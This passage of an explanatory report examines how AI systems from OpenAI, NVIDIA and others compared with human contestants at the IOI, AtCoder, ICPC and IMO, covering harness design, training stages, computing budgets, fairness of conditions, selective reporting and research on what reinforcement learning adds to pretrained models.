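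The earlier tests that Minaiev mentioned used past contests, with the usual risk of contamination. D and E were new, so the hours the system spent on them are better evidence of how it handles an unfamiliar problem. The system's similarity to GPT-5.6 also makes the result easier to examine than OpenAI's ICPC win, which relied partly on an unreleased model. Outsiders can try a similar model on the same five problems, but they cannot reproduce the harness or its budget, because OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing the system used in this final or the one in 2025. Without that figure, nobody can tell how much of the margin came from a better model and how much from using more computing.

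OpenAI's sponsorship gave it a financial tie to the organisers of a contest in which it competed. This is unlikely to have affected the marks, since AtCoder's software ran every program on hidden tests. It could more easily have affected the terms of the match, such as how much computing the organisers allowed, but their known choices favoured the human contestants. AtCoder chose a heuristic problem that was supposed to suit people, and it offered a "Humanity Prevails Award" of 600,000 yen, on top of the first prize of 1,000,000 yen, to any finalist who won a division and beat the AI. Nobody earned the award, and at the closing ceremony the organisers gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards.

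Each division's result comes from one contest, with a single task in the heuristic final and five in the algorithm final. People's results vary considerably from one final to the next. For example, tour1st had the best human score but ranked fifth among the finalists by AtCoder rating. A different set of problems might have produced another human leader and a narrower gap. Chance is less likely to explain the whole result, because the system won two very different kinds of contest within a few days.

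## The International Olympiad in Informatics, 2024 to 2026

In August 2026, a system from the chip maker NVIDIA scored more points than any student on the problems of that year's International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). The run was unofficial, and the IOI did not supervise it. However, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, describe the model's training and its harness in detail, whereas OpenAI disclosed little about the systems that won at the ICPC and AtCoder. The paper's measurements can be used to estimate how much imitation, reinforcement learning and test-time compute each contribute to such a score.

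### Credit for partial solutions

Students compete individually at the IOI and have five hours to work on three problems on each of two days. Each problem is worth 100 points, so a perfect score is 600. Under the IOI 2026 rules, students write programs in C++, have no internet access and may submit up to 50 programs for each problem. Roughly the top one in twelve contestants win gold medals.

A program at the IOI can earn partial credit for a problem, whereas one at the ICPC earns nothing unless it solves the whole problem. The setters divide each IOI problem into subtasks, which usually range from small or simple inputs to the full problem. A program's score on a subtask is its lowest score on any test in that subtask, and a student keeps the best score from any of their programs on each subtask. In the rules' example, one program earns 30 and 10 points on two subtasks and another earns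 0 and 40. Each program totals 40 points, but the student gets 30 + 40 = 70.

Some problems also reward efficiency. One is *Message*, from 2024, which *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (Alarifi and Alam, 2026) later used to test a model. The task is to send a string of bits in packets of 31. An adversary can change 15 bits in every packet, at fixed positions that the sender knows and the receiver does not. A simple program fills each packet with 31 copies of one bit. At least 16 copies arrive unchanged, so the receiver can always recover the bit by majority vote, but a message of 1,000 bits takes 1,000 packets.

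A better program uses this trick only for the first 31 packets, to identify the 16 safe positions for the receiver. Each later packet can then carry 16 bits of the message, so the program needs 63 more packets, for a total of 94. Both programs deliver the right message, but the second scores higher because it uses fewer packets.

Students can submit up to 50 programs per problem, and the grading system reports each program's score on every subtask soon after it is submitted. A student would have to submit a program every two minutes to use all 150 submissions in a session, so the limit restricts a computer much more than a person.

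### Choosing 50 programs from thousands

OpenAI competed in 2024 with o1-ioi, a version of o1 with extra reinforcement learning on programming problems. According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a paper by the company's researchers, the system had ten hours and could make up to 50 submissions per problem, the same limits as the students. It scored 213 points, close to the middle of the field.

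The model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask, and the researchers designed a procedure for choosing which to submit. To test these candidates, the model also wrote small programs that generated random inputs, and others that checked whether those inputs obeyed the subtask's limits. The procedure ran every candidate on 256 valid inputs and grouped together those that always gave the same outputs. It ranked the groups using a trained scoring function and penalties for failed tests. Then it submitted the best candidate from the top group, starting with the hardest subtask.

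Choosing 50 programs at random would have earned an average of 156 points, so the selection procedure added 57. When the researchers raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem and dropped the procedure, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold threshold of about 360. The model had written enough good programs for a gold medal, but the selection procedure had not picked enough of them.

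OpenAI later tried the same six problems with o3, which scored 395.64 with only 50 submissions per problem. It wrote 1,024 programs for each problem as a whole, and the researchers submitted the 50 on which it had spent the most computation. During reinforcement learning, o3 had learned on its own to check its work, often by writing a second program that was slow but easy to get right and comparing the two programs' outputs on small inputs.

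*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* concludes that large-scale reinforcement learning made the hand-built selection unnecessary. That is fair for the elaborate procedure of 2024, but o3 still needed many attempts and a rule for picking some of them. OpenAI also ran the test after the contest, although it says that the model's training data ended before then and that a search of the data found none of the problems.

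### Sixth place in 2025

In 2025 the IOI had an online track for AI systems. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* reports that OpenAI's entry scored higher than every other AI system and all but five of the 330 human contestants. OpenAI used several general-purpose models and trained none of them specifically for the IOI. Its entry had the same time limit and 50-submission limit as the human contestants.

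Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Highlights API-Powered Automation in IOI Online AI Track* (2025) reports OpenAI's statement that entrants in this track collected the problems and submitted programs over the internet without direct supervision. The organisers could therefore confirm only the programs' scores, as with Gemini at the ICPC.

In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) also reached gold on the same problems, using many attempts by gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. Their harness, GenCluster, generates many programs, groups them by behaviour, ranks the groups and submits from them in turn. When Ficek and colleagues later gave gpt-oss-120b one attempt per problem, it averaged about 244 points, below the 2025 gold threshold of 438.3. If the two tests are comparable, the harness contributed almost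 200 points.

*LiveOIBench* (Zou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) collected 403 problems from 72 contests at 14 informatics olympiads, held between 2023 and 2025, along with the official tests and the human results. Each of 34 models wrote eight programs per problem, and the best one counted. GPT-5, a public model, scored highest, beating 82% of the human contestants on average and reaching gold level in half of the contests. OpenAI's IOI entry placed sixth among 330 students, ahead of more than 98% of them. It combined several models and could submit more programs, which may explain much of the difference.

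GPT-5 fully solved 63% of the *LiveOIBench* problems. It did best on problems that need standard mathematics or a well-known technique, with success rates above 70%. It solved only 38% of tree problems, which often depend on a new observation about how the parts of a structure fit together.

Zou and colleagues also checked whether models were repeating solutions they had seen. They used a code plagiarism detector to compare GPT-5's successful programs with the official solutions and found a median similarity of only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model was not copying the official code, though it could have learned the underlying ideas from other people's solutions. Models also did no better on problems from before their training cutoff than on later ones, as they probably would have if they had memorised the answers.

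### An unofficial win in 2026

The 2026 IOI took place in Tashkent in August. IOI Statistics lists 375 contestants and 31 gold medals, awarded for scores of at least 361.12. Xu Qiwen of China won with 498.27 points, according to People's Daily's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026).

NVIDIA ran its system, Competition Ultra-CC, during the official sessions, before the problems were public. It scored 535.4 points, 37 more than Xu and 174 above the gold medal cutoff. Ficek and colleagues say the system used the contest's submission platform and kept to the students' limits on time, submissions and internet access. The run was unsupervised, so the evidence that it met these conditions comes only from NVIDIA. Ficek and colleagues know of no earlier AI system that outscored the best student on any set of IOI problems.

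Neither Xu nor the system came close to 600 points, so there was no ceiling effect like the one that produced the tie at the 2026 mathematical olympiad. But the gap between their scores is small compared with the system's variation between runs. In five runs after the contest, with a simpler version of the harness, NVIDIA's system scored between 495.0 and 545.8 points, with an average of 521.72. The lowest score would have put it just behind Xu.

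The IOI had considered holding an official AI contest in Tashkent. The IOI International Committee's *Minutes of 9 February to 13 February Meetings* (2026) record that its president, Sun Teck Tan, wanted a more formal contest than the 2025 track. The committee's secretary pointed out that members had not yet agreed to this, and they set up a working group. It is unclear whether the contest went ahead, and no other developer appears to have reported a live result from Tashkent.

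### How GenCorrect works

NVIDIA's harness, GenCorrect, works on each problem in five rounds. In the first, the model sees only the problem statement and writes up to 200 programs. It is told to choose one subtask for each program and try to solve that. The harness then picks ten of the programs to submit, so five rounds use up the 50 submissions.

The harness picks the ten for variety. Many of the 200 programs may follow the same idea, and if the idea is wrong, ten versions of it will waste ten submissions. GenCorrect gives each pair of programs c and z a similarity, sim(c, z), based on the short stretches of code they share. Starting with one program, it repeatedly adds the candidate c for which

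the smallest value of 1 − sim(c, z), over all programs z already chosen,

is as large as possible. Suppose it has chosen two programs so far. Candidate X has similarities of 0.9 and 0.2 to them, and candidate Y has similarities of 0.5 and 0.4. X is nearly a copy of one of the chosen programs, so its smallest value is 0.1. For Y the smallest value is 0.5, and the harness chooses Y.

Once it has ten programs, GenCorrect groups each remaining candidate with whichever of the ten it most resembles, then submits one program from each group. It gives priority to programs that look complete and, other things being equal, to longer ones. This selection method is much cruder than OpenAI's 2024 procedure, which ran the candidates and compared their outputs. GenCorrect relies more on feedback from its submissions.

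The grading system returns each program's score on every subtask, and the harness records the best score so far. If s(c, t) is the score of program c on subtask t, the record A after round r is

Aᵣ(t) = max(Aᵣ₋₁(t), highest s(c, t) among the programs submitted in round r).

In an invented example, a problem has subtasks worth 20, 30 and 50 points. In the first round, one program earns the 20 points and another earns the 30, so the record is 20, 30, 0. In the second round, the model receives the problem again, along with the record and a few earlier programs and their scores. It is instructed to choose a subtask that still lacks full marks, normally the one with the most points left, here the 50-point one. It may borrow from the earlier programs or ignore them. If it writes a program that solves only the last subtask, the total is 100, because the IOI adds up the best score on each subtask.

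NVIDIA changed the last round for the live contest. The model wrote 1,000 programs for each problem instead of 200, and the harness chose among them by a method adapted from GenCluster. The model wrote generators and checkers for test inputs, as o1-ioi had done, and the harness kept 100 valid inputs. The harness ran every program on all of them, ranked the programs with a scoring script that the model had also written, and submitted the top ten. The live score was about 14 points above the average of the five later runs, which used the ordinary last round, but within their range. The change may have helped, but one live run can't show that it did.

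### Where the points came from

Ficek and colleagues measured each stage on the 2025 problems, which they had kept out of the training data. They tested Nano-CC, which has 30 billion parameters (internal numbers) and uses 3 billion of them for each token, and Ultra-CC, which has 550 billion and uses 55 billion. This Ultra-CC is the general version, which NVIDIA later adapted for the live contest. In the table, one attempt means one program per problem.

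| Stage | Nano-CC | Ultra-CC |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, one attempt | 130 | 273 |
| After supervised fine-tuning, one attempt | 280 | 304 |
| After reinforcement learning, one attempt | 291 | not used |
| GenCorrect, after one round | 361 | 344 |
| GenCorrect, after five rounds | 468 | 502 |

In one attempt, neither model came near the 438.3 points required for gold. Nano-CC passed that score after four rounds of GenCorrect, and Ultra-CC after three.

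Nano-CC gained 338 points in total, of which 150 came from supervised fine-tuning, 11 from reinforcement learning and 177 from GenCorrect. These shares depend on the order of the stages. Reinforcement learning added about 19 points when the researchers applied it directly to the original model, still far fewer than supervised fine-tuning added. The stages also overlap, because some of the worked solutions used in fine-tuning show a model improving an earlier program, the same task Nano-CC is later given in GenCorrect.

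NVIDIA used little reinforcement learning compared with supervised fine-tuning. The version it kept had trained for 39 reinforcement learning steps, with 16 attempts at each of 64 prompts per step, or about 40,000 attempts. In supervised fine-tuning, the same model had made three passes through 1.2 million worked solutions. Reinforcement learning improved GrandCode's solver much more, so the 11 points do not measure what the method can do in general.

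The reward also ignored the contest's partial credit. A program earned 1 for full marks and 0 for anything less, even 90 points out of 100. Like GrandCode's developers, NVIDIA used GRPO, here comparing each attempt's reward with the average of the other 15 at the same prompt. If four of the 16 succeed, a successful attempt gets 1 − 3/15 = 0.8 and a failed one gets 0 − 4/15, or about −0.27, before any scaling. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every attempt gets 0, so only problems that the model solves some of the time contribute to training.

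In Ultra-CC's case, GenCorrect's large share is easy to explain. When the researchers let the model write 200 programs per problem and counted the best score on each subtask, as if it could submit all of them, it averaged 505 points. With GenCorrect, it earned only 344 points from the first ten submissions but reached 502 by the end of the fifth round. Nano-CC's two scores were also close, at 461 with the 200 programs and 468 with GenCorrect. GenCorrect therefore mostly helped each model earn, within 50 submissions, about the points it could get from 200 independent programs, which o1-ioi had failed to do in 2024.

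Detailed feedback seems to have been important for this. At the 2025 ICPC World Finals, where problems carry no partial credit, Ultra-CC solved an average of 9.0 of the 12 problems after one round and 9.6 after two, then stopped improving. Ficek and colleagues suggest that a plain rejection gives the model too little information to improve on.

### What "supervised fine-tuning alone" leaves out

In the last stage of training, NVIDIA specialised Ultra-CC for programming contests "with SFT alone", in the paper's words, because reinforcement learning on such a large model would have exceeded the team's computing budget. The phrase covers only that stage, so Ultra-CC's result does not show that a system can beat the best student without reinforcement learning.

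That stage began with a version of NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Ultra that had already been trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. NVIDIA had made this version as a teacher, to distill its reasoning ability into the company's general-purpose model. The 273 points in the table appear to belong to the released general-purpose model, so the rise to 304 does not exactly measure what supervised fine-tuning added.

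The worked solutions that Ultra-CC imitated in this stage also came from other reasoning models. For the general version of Ultra-CC, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote 477,642 of them, based on a collection of 22,000 problems from contests and programming websites, most of them written by people. Reasoning models usually gain much of their ability through reinforcement learning, and a model that imitates their working indirectly acquires some of that ability.

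For the live contest, NVIDIA replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a stronger teacher, GLM-5.2. In one attempt at the 2025 problems, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 332 points and the student model trained on its solutions scored 304. GLM-5.2 scored 396 and its student 356. Both students scored below their teachers, as expected with distillation. The gains that took Ultra-CC past Xu's score came from making many attempts and learning from the results.

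### The computing behind the score

The importance of many attempts also shows in NVIDIA's decision before the contest to use a faster but weaker version of its model. Its engineers stored the model's parameters with less precision and made other changes to speed it up. These changes raised its output from 199 to 737 tokens per second on each processor, but lowered its score in one attempt at the 2025 problems from 356 to 317.

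In the live run, the system could write 1,800 programs for each problem, or 5,400 in a five-hour session. On the 2025 problems, the model had averaged about 84,000 tokens per program. A single processor at the faster speed would need about a week to write 5,400 programs of that length. NVIDIA used as many as 760 of its GB300 processors at once.

A student has one workstation. Ficek and colleagues acknowledge that they compare a whole system with people under the same time and submission limits, but not with equal resources. They also caution that their findings may not extend beyond competitive programming.

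### One final program per problem

Other models have since done better with much simpler setups. Vals AI's *IOI* (2026) ranks models on the problems of 2024, 2025 and 2026. Each model works as an agent in OpenCode, a general-purpose coding tool, where it can write, run and revise programs but has no internet access. It submits one final program per problem and, unlike human contestants, gets no scores from the official grader while it works.

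By 19 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on the problems from all three years. Their score on the 2026 problems was 600 points, compared with Xu's 498.27. GPT-6 Astra took an average of 32 minutes per problem and cost $6.50. At that pace, it would finish a session's three problems in about 95 minutes, compared with the five hours students are given.

Vals AI ran these tests after the contest, when solutions were available, but says that developers had trained the models before the 2026 problems came out. Contamination could still have helped the models on problems from the two earlier years. There is also a ceiling effect again, because two of the scores were perfect.

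A few months earlier, a single program from a leading model could earn much less. Alarifi and Alam gave GPT-5.5 three IOI problems, 81 times each, varying the wording of the instructions. The model worked at medium effort and could not test its programs before submitting them. It averaged about 67, 31 (on *Message*) and 25 points out of 100. It beat the average contestant on one problem and scored below the average gold medallist on all three.

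## How equal the contests were and which people were beaten

AI systems trailed the best students at the mathematical olympiad in July 2025, and by August 2026 they had beaten the best human contestants at several programming contests. But some of these contests excluded the strongest people in the field, and the systems rarely worked under quite the same conditions as the contestants.

| Contest | Who may enter | Best human result | Best AI result at the time | Who marked and supervised | Outcome for AI |
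|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | School students, up to six per country | 42 of 42 points | 35 | IMO coordinators marked Google DeepMind's proofs, and former medallists marked OpenAI's; the IMO could not check the methods | Trailed |
| IMO 2026 | School students, up to six per country | 42 of 42 points | 42 | IMO organisers marked the official entries | Tied |
| ICPC World Finals 2025 | University teams of three | 11 of 12 problems | 12 | An ICPC judge checked OpenAI's programs alongside the students' | Beat |
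| Codeforces Round 1088 (2026) | Anyone, but no AI systems | First place among people (turmax) | First to solve every problem (GrandCode) | The site's automatic judge; nobody supervised the secret entry | Beat everyone who took part |
| AtCoder World Tour Finals 2026 | Twelve qualifiers in each division, students or not | Three of five problems (algorithm) | All five problems (algorithm); first place (heuristic) | AtCoder's software, in an announced match | Beat, in both divisions |
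| IOI 2026 | School students, up to four per country | 498.27 of 600 points | 535.4 | The contest's submission platform; nobody supervised the run | Beat, unofficially |

### Who could compete

The IMO and the IOI admit only school students, and both limit the number from each country. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* points out that a country may send six students whatever its population or school system, so some contestants are probably not among the world's best. The limits also keep out strong students from strong countries. Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026) reports that China's four contestants came first, third, 13th and 38th out of nearly 400. A fifth Chinese student could probably have beaten most of the contestants.

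These limits matter more for claims that a system beat a certain percentage of contestants than for claims that it beat the winner. A country's best student can usually get a place, so it is reasonable to treat the winner of an olympiad as the best school student in the world.

The ICPC draws on a larger pool. Lin and Cheng say that nearly 3,000 universities take part each year and that 139 reached the 2025 finals. But all the contestants are students, and many of the strongest competitive programmers graduated long ago.

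Only Codeforces and AtCoder test a system against the strongest contestants of any age. On Codeforces, people choose which rounds to enter, so first place in one round may not mean much. The AtCoder final is better evidence because its contestants had to qualify, although a few of the best were missing. One was maroonrk, who has ranked in the Codeforces top ten but could not compete in the algorithm final because he had set its problems.

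The mathematics results compare systems with school students, not adult mathematicians. Students who have trained for years on competition problems may well be faster at them than most professionals, whose work rarely involves solving a problem in an afternoon. In Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*, Andrew Paul writes that many mathematicians would need longer than the time allowed to solve even one IMO problem.

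### Tao's objection

In July 2025, just after the first gold-level scores, Terence Tao set out the main objection to comparing the systems with contestants. He imagined an IMO team whose leader changes the conditions. The leader might give the students several days for each problem, or put them in a machine where months pass during four and a half hours outside. The leader might also rewrite the problems in a more convenient form, hand out textbooks and proof-checking software, let the students work together, or give hints that steer them away from approaches the leader knows will fail. All six students might attempt every problem, with the leader handing in only the best solution. If none was good enough, the team could withdraw without anyone learning that it had entered.

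In every version, students still write all the solutions. But Tao argued that a student or team that might miss bronze under the normal rules could reliably win gold under some of the other versions.

An invented example shows that choosing among attempts can be enough. Suppose a student has a 30% chance of writing a complete proof for each of the six problems, and otherwise earns nothing. The student's average score is 0.3 × 42 = 12.6 points, well below the 19 needed for bronze in 2025. Now suppose six such students attempt every problem independently, and their leader can always recognise a correct proof. For each problem, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

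1 − (1 − 0.3)⁶ ≈ 0.88.

The average score rises to about 37, above the gold threshold of 35. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so here pass@1 is 30% and pass@6 is 88%.

Tao's changes would not help much unless the students already had some chance of success. If each had a 1% chance, at least one of six would succeed less than 6% of the time, and most people could not solve an IMO problem in any number of attempts. The changes could therefore turn a good student into a gold medallist, but they would do little for an average one. Tao warned only against "overly simplistic apples-to-apples comparisons" when the competitors had chosen their own test conditions, and said that he was not criticising any one result.

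### How each condition affected the comparison

Parallel attempts favour AI systems, probably more than any other difference between the contests. Emily Riehl, writing in Scientific American, compares the practice to several students working separately and submitting only the best solution. She expects human scores would also improve if the rules allowed this. A limit on submissions does not remove the advantage, because NVIDIA's system could generate 1,800 programs for each IOI problem and submit 50 of them, while a student has time to write only a few.

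Computing power has much the same effect as Tao's time machine. In a five-hour IOI session, NVIDIA's hundreds of processors could do as much work as one processor running for about five months. OpenAI has not published a comparable figure for its ICPC or AtCoder systems.

Typing speed also favours the systems, especially at the ICPC, where three students share a computer. Arizona State University describes one of its finalists still typing with less than two minutes left while two teammates checked the screen. A model can write out a short program in seconds. Slow typing might stop a team from submitting a solution it has already worked out, but it doesn't explain why only four of the 139 teams submitted anything for Problem C. Typing speed matters even less at AtCoder's algorithm final, where the programs are short. That final also lasted seven hours in 2026, compared with five in AtCoder's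 *World Tour Finals 2025 Algorithm* (2025).

At the programming contests, people and systems usually received the same feedback on their submissions, but the systems could do more with it. After each round of results, NVIDIA's system could write 200 new programs for a problem. GrandCode had another advantage on Codeforces because it could learn from submissions made through other accounts. Vals AI's later tests on IOI problems favoured people because the models saw no official scores.

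Both sides could run code at the ICPC, the IOI and AtCoder, although a system can test many programs at once. Google's Codeforces rating for Gemini 3 Deep Think was obtained without tools, which put the model at a disadvantage because people on the site can test their programs. In mathematics, AxiomProver had a large advantage over students because it could check every step in Lean, whereas a student with pen and paper has no independent way to check a proof for gaps.

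A late start could help a system if information reached it before it began. Gemini started the ICPC problems ten minutes after the students, when the teams had solved only Problem L, so the scoreboard could have shown little more than that L was easy. The 2026 IMO is harder to judge because companies received the problems after the students had finished, and other people could have started working out solutions by then.

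It is also unknown whether the systems received hints. In the discussion below *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, one commenter noted that nobody had published the full instructions given to the 2025 systems, and that a few words could make a problem much easier. Problem 4 asked for all possible first terms of a sequence, all of which are multiples of 6. The commenter would have counted any mention of the number 6 in the instructions for that problem as cheating. There is no evidence that either company gave such a hint.

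People also get tired and nervous. Xu Qiwen, the IOI winner, told a Chinese news outlet that his first day had gone badly and that he was very nervous before the second.

### Judging a system or a single attempt

Despite these differences, the models and the humans faced the same problems and, in most cases, had the same time limit and number of submissions. It can also be fair to judge many copies of a model by their combined result, since running many copies is a normal way to use a model and any customer with enough money can do it. The ICPC similarly ranks teams of three by their joint result, not by each member's ability.

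The number of discarded drafts doesn't matter, though the cost does, if the question is what a system can produce by a deadline. By this standard, OpenAI's system beat every university team at the ICPC and every finalist at AtCoder, and NVIDIA's system beat Xu. Tao's objection then matters mainly for close results and for comparisons between models. A few extra attempts might make the difference between 34 points and 35, but a correct program for a problem that no team solved is correct however many attempts it took.

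The whole system's score is the wrong measure if someone wants to know how skilled one attempt is. Suppose a system makes 1,000 independent attempts at a problem, always recognises a correct one, and solves the problem 90% of the time. The success rate of a single attempt is the value of p for which

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.9,

which is about 0.23%. A contest result alone cannot distinguish this system from one that writes a single solution and is right nine times in ten.

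The best evidence about single attempts at the IMO comes from Claude Opus 5, which wrote 24 accepted proofs on the 2026 problems without tools or a harness. NVIDIA's system did better than the best student, but a typical single attempt probably did not, because its single attempts on the previous year's IOI problems fell well short of gold. OpenAI has not said how many attempts its systems made in the ICPC and AtCoder contests, so it is unclear how well a single attempt would have done.

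### Failed entries

The silent withdrawal in Tao's example could happen in practice because developers can usually choose whether to announce a result. Suppose ten companies enter a contest, each with an independent 10% chance of a gold-level score, and only those that succeed announce their results. The chance of at least one announcement is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

*IMO 2025* (2025), an account by a volunteer who helped with problem-setting and grading that year, calls for an independent arbiter to set and publish the conditions for AI entries. It also describes claims of official grading as "misrepresentations at best", because having a few coordinators check a proof is not equivalent to the IMO's full process. This criticism applies most clearly to the quick checks at the closing party. DeepMind's score has stronger support, because the IMO's president publicly confirmed it.

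The reporting still had the same weakness a year later. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), a Ukrainian version of the AFP report, names two companies whose solutions went to the IMO's organisers, and both had perfect scores. Other companies may have entered without disclosing a lower score, or there may have been no other entrants.

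The unofficial results are more open to selective reporting. NVIDIA could have said nothing if its system had lost to Xu, and only GrandCode's developers know whether it entered other Codeforces rounds. NVIDIA did publish five later runs, one of which would have finished just behind Xu.

Selective reporting is much less of a concern for AtCoder's finals, because AtCoder announced OpenAI's entry as part of the contest and a defeat would have been public, as OpenAI's second place was in 2025. Selective reporting also becomes a weaker explanation as successes accumulate. It could more easily explain a single gold-level score than perfect scores by several models on the same IMO paper, some of them in tests run by outsiders.

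### Leaked solutions and familiar problems

Contamination is a serious concern when models are tested on past problems, as they were for most of the Codeforces ratings. A live contest largely rules out leaked solutions, but a model may still have seen an older problem that depends on the same idea.

In the comments on the coordinator's post, the reader who found DeepMind's proof for Problem 1 neater than the usual approach wondered whether the training data had included an equivalent problem. Another reader thought the two approaches were about equally neat for most of the proof. Neither identified an earlier equivalent problem, so its presence in the training data remains a suspicion.

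NVIDIA's training data shows how much related material a system can learn from. Ficek and colleagues trained on 22,000 problems, which a student solving one a day would need 60 years to finish. They removed their test problems and any duplicates, but the training set still included two decades of contests from 16 regional and international series. Removing copies of a test problem does not remove the techniques needed to solve it.

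Students also prepare with old problems, which is not considered cheating, and some have competed before. The Mathematical Association of America notes that Alexander Wang, one of the seven students with full marks in 2026, was competing at his fourth IMO. But the systems have seen far more problems than students have, which helps most when a new problem can be solved with a known technique. A high score on such problems is weaker evidence that a system can find new ideas.

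The 2025 IMO results fit this pattern, since both leading systems solved the five accessible problems and failed on the unusual sixth. In AtCoder's 2026 algorithm final, the system solved the last two problems only after hours of failed attempts, so familiarity is a less convincing explanation there.

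## What reinforcement learning added to the pretrained model

Researchers have disputed since 2025 how much of a reasoning model's ability comes from reinforcement learning and how much was already in the pretrained model. Some argue that reinforcement learning only makes a model reliable at solving problems it could already solve occasionally. Others argue that it can teach a model to solve problems the pretrained model would almost never solve. The answer affects how far a reasoning model can go beyond the human text it was pretrained on.

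### How a group of attempts changes the model

Most of the experiments use GRPO or a close variant, as NVIDIA and GrandCode's developers did. DeepSeek introduced the method, and *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the de facto algorithm for RLVR. For each attempt i in a group, with reward rᵢ (usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one), the software calculates an advantage:

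Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and attempts with a negative advantage less probable. The larger the advantage in either direction, the larger the change. Older methods train a second network to estimate the model's expected score on each problem, while GRPO uses the group's average score instead.

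Five of the 16 attempts at the square-root equation in the earlier example were right. The table shows the advantages for that group of 16 and for three other groups.

| Right answers out of 16 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 1.48 | −0.67 |
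| 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

When one attempt at a problem succeeds and 15 fail, training reinforces the successful attempt very strongly. This is partly because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is small when nearly all the attempts get the same reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias that some researchers remove. But removing it also gives less weight to problems with only a few successes, which may be the most useful ones.

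The software adds a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so when all 16 attempts are wrong, every advantage is 0. The model learns nothing from such a problem, even if one attempt was a single step from the answer and the rest were nonsense. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model most needs to improve on these problems.

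Rare successes cause nearly the same difficulty. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 85% of its groups of 16 attempts contain no success. If it succeeded once in 10,000 attempts, it would need more than 600 groups, on average, to get one it could learn from.

### What happens with many attempts

For independent attempts that each succeed with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of a model's k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over a set of problems. Pass@1 measures how reliable the model is, while pass@k for a large k measures the share of problems it can solve at all, called its coverage.

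*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The mathematics tests used pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a LLaMA model with 8 billion, on six sets of problems ranging from school arithmetic to the AIME, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the pretrained models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set, the 32-billion-parameter pretrained model was about nine points ahead with 128 attempts. Tests on programming and on problems with pictures gave similar results, although the starting models in those tests had already had some fine-tuning.

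The researchers also trained the 7-billion-parameter model themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and followed its progress. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
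| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Coverage fell slightly even on the problems used in reinforcement learning. It also fell on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. The pretrained model solved 23 at least once, while a version trained by reinforcement learning solved 19, all of them among those 23.

A model can become ten times as reliable and still lose coverage. Suppose the pretrained model solves one problem with probability 0.05 and another with probability 0.01, and after training the probabilities are 0.6 and 0. The average success rate rises from 0.03 to 0.3, but the model can no longer solve the second problem, however many attempts it gets.

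| Attempts per problem | Pretrained model, mean pass@k | Trained model, mean pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

The pretrained model overtakes the trained model at 28 attempts. The trained model could have lost the ability to solve the second problem because it uses the same weights for both problems. Training strengthens whatever approach works on the first problem, and if that approach fails on the second, the model stops producing the rare attempts that used to solve it. Successes on the second problem are too infrequent to counteract this.

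Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already write, but does not give it new ones. By contrast, they found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained by distillation on DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions solved more problems than its pretrained version, however many attempts both had.

In their conference talk on the work, Yue and colleagues compare language models with AlphaGo, the Go program that in 2016 played a move no expert expected. A Go program can start from random play and still earn rewards often enough to learn. A language model has so many more possible outputs that it earns rewards only for text close to what it already tends to write. Text far from this is mostly nonsense, and training makes it even rarer.

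### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pass@k counts an answer as correct even if the model reached it by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting the right one at least once in 1,024 tries. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) also warns about lucky guesses on tests with few possible answers.

One of the solutions that Yue and colleagues print as an example of the pretrained model's correct reasoning shows how hard luck is to rule out. In the problem, each of a town's 900 residents owns a bag of candy hearts, 195 own a diamond ring, 367 own golf clubs and 562 own a garden spade. Exactly 437 people own two of these things and 234 own three. How many own all four? The four totals add up to 2,024, which counts people with two things twice, people with three things three times, and so on. If X people own all four,

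2,024 − 437 − 2 × 234 − 3X = 900,

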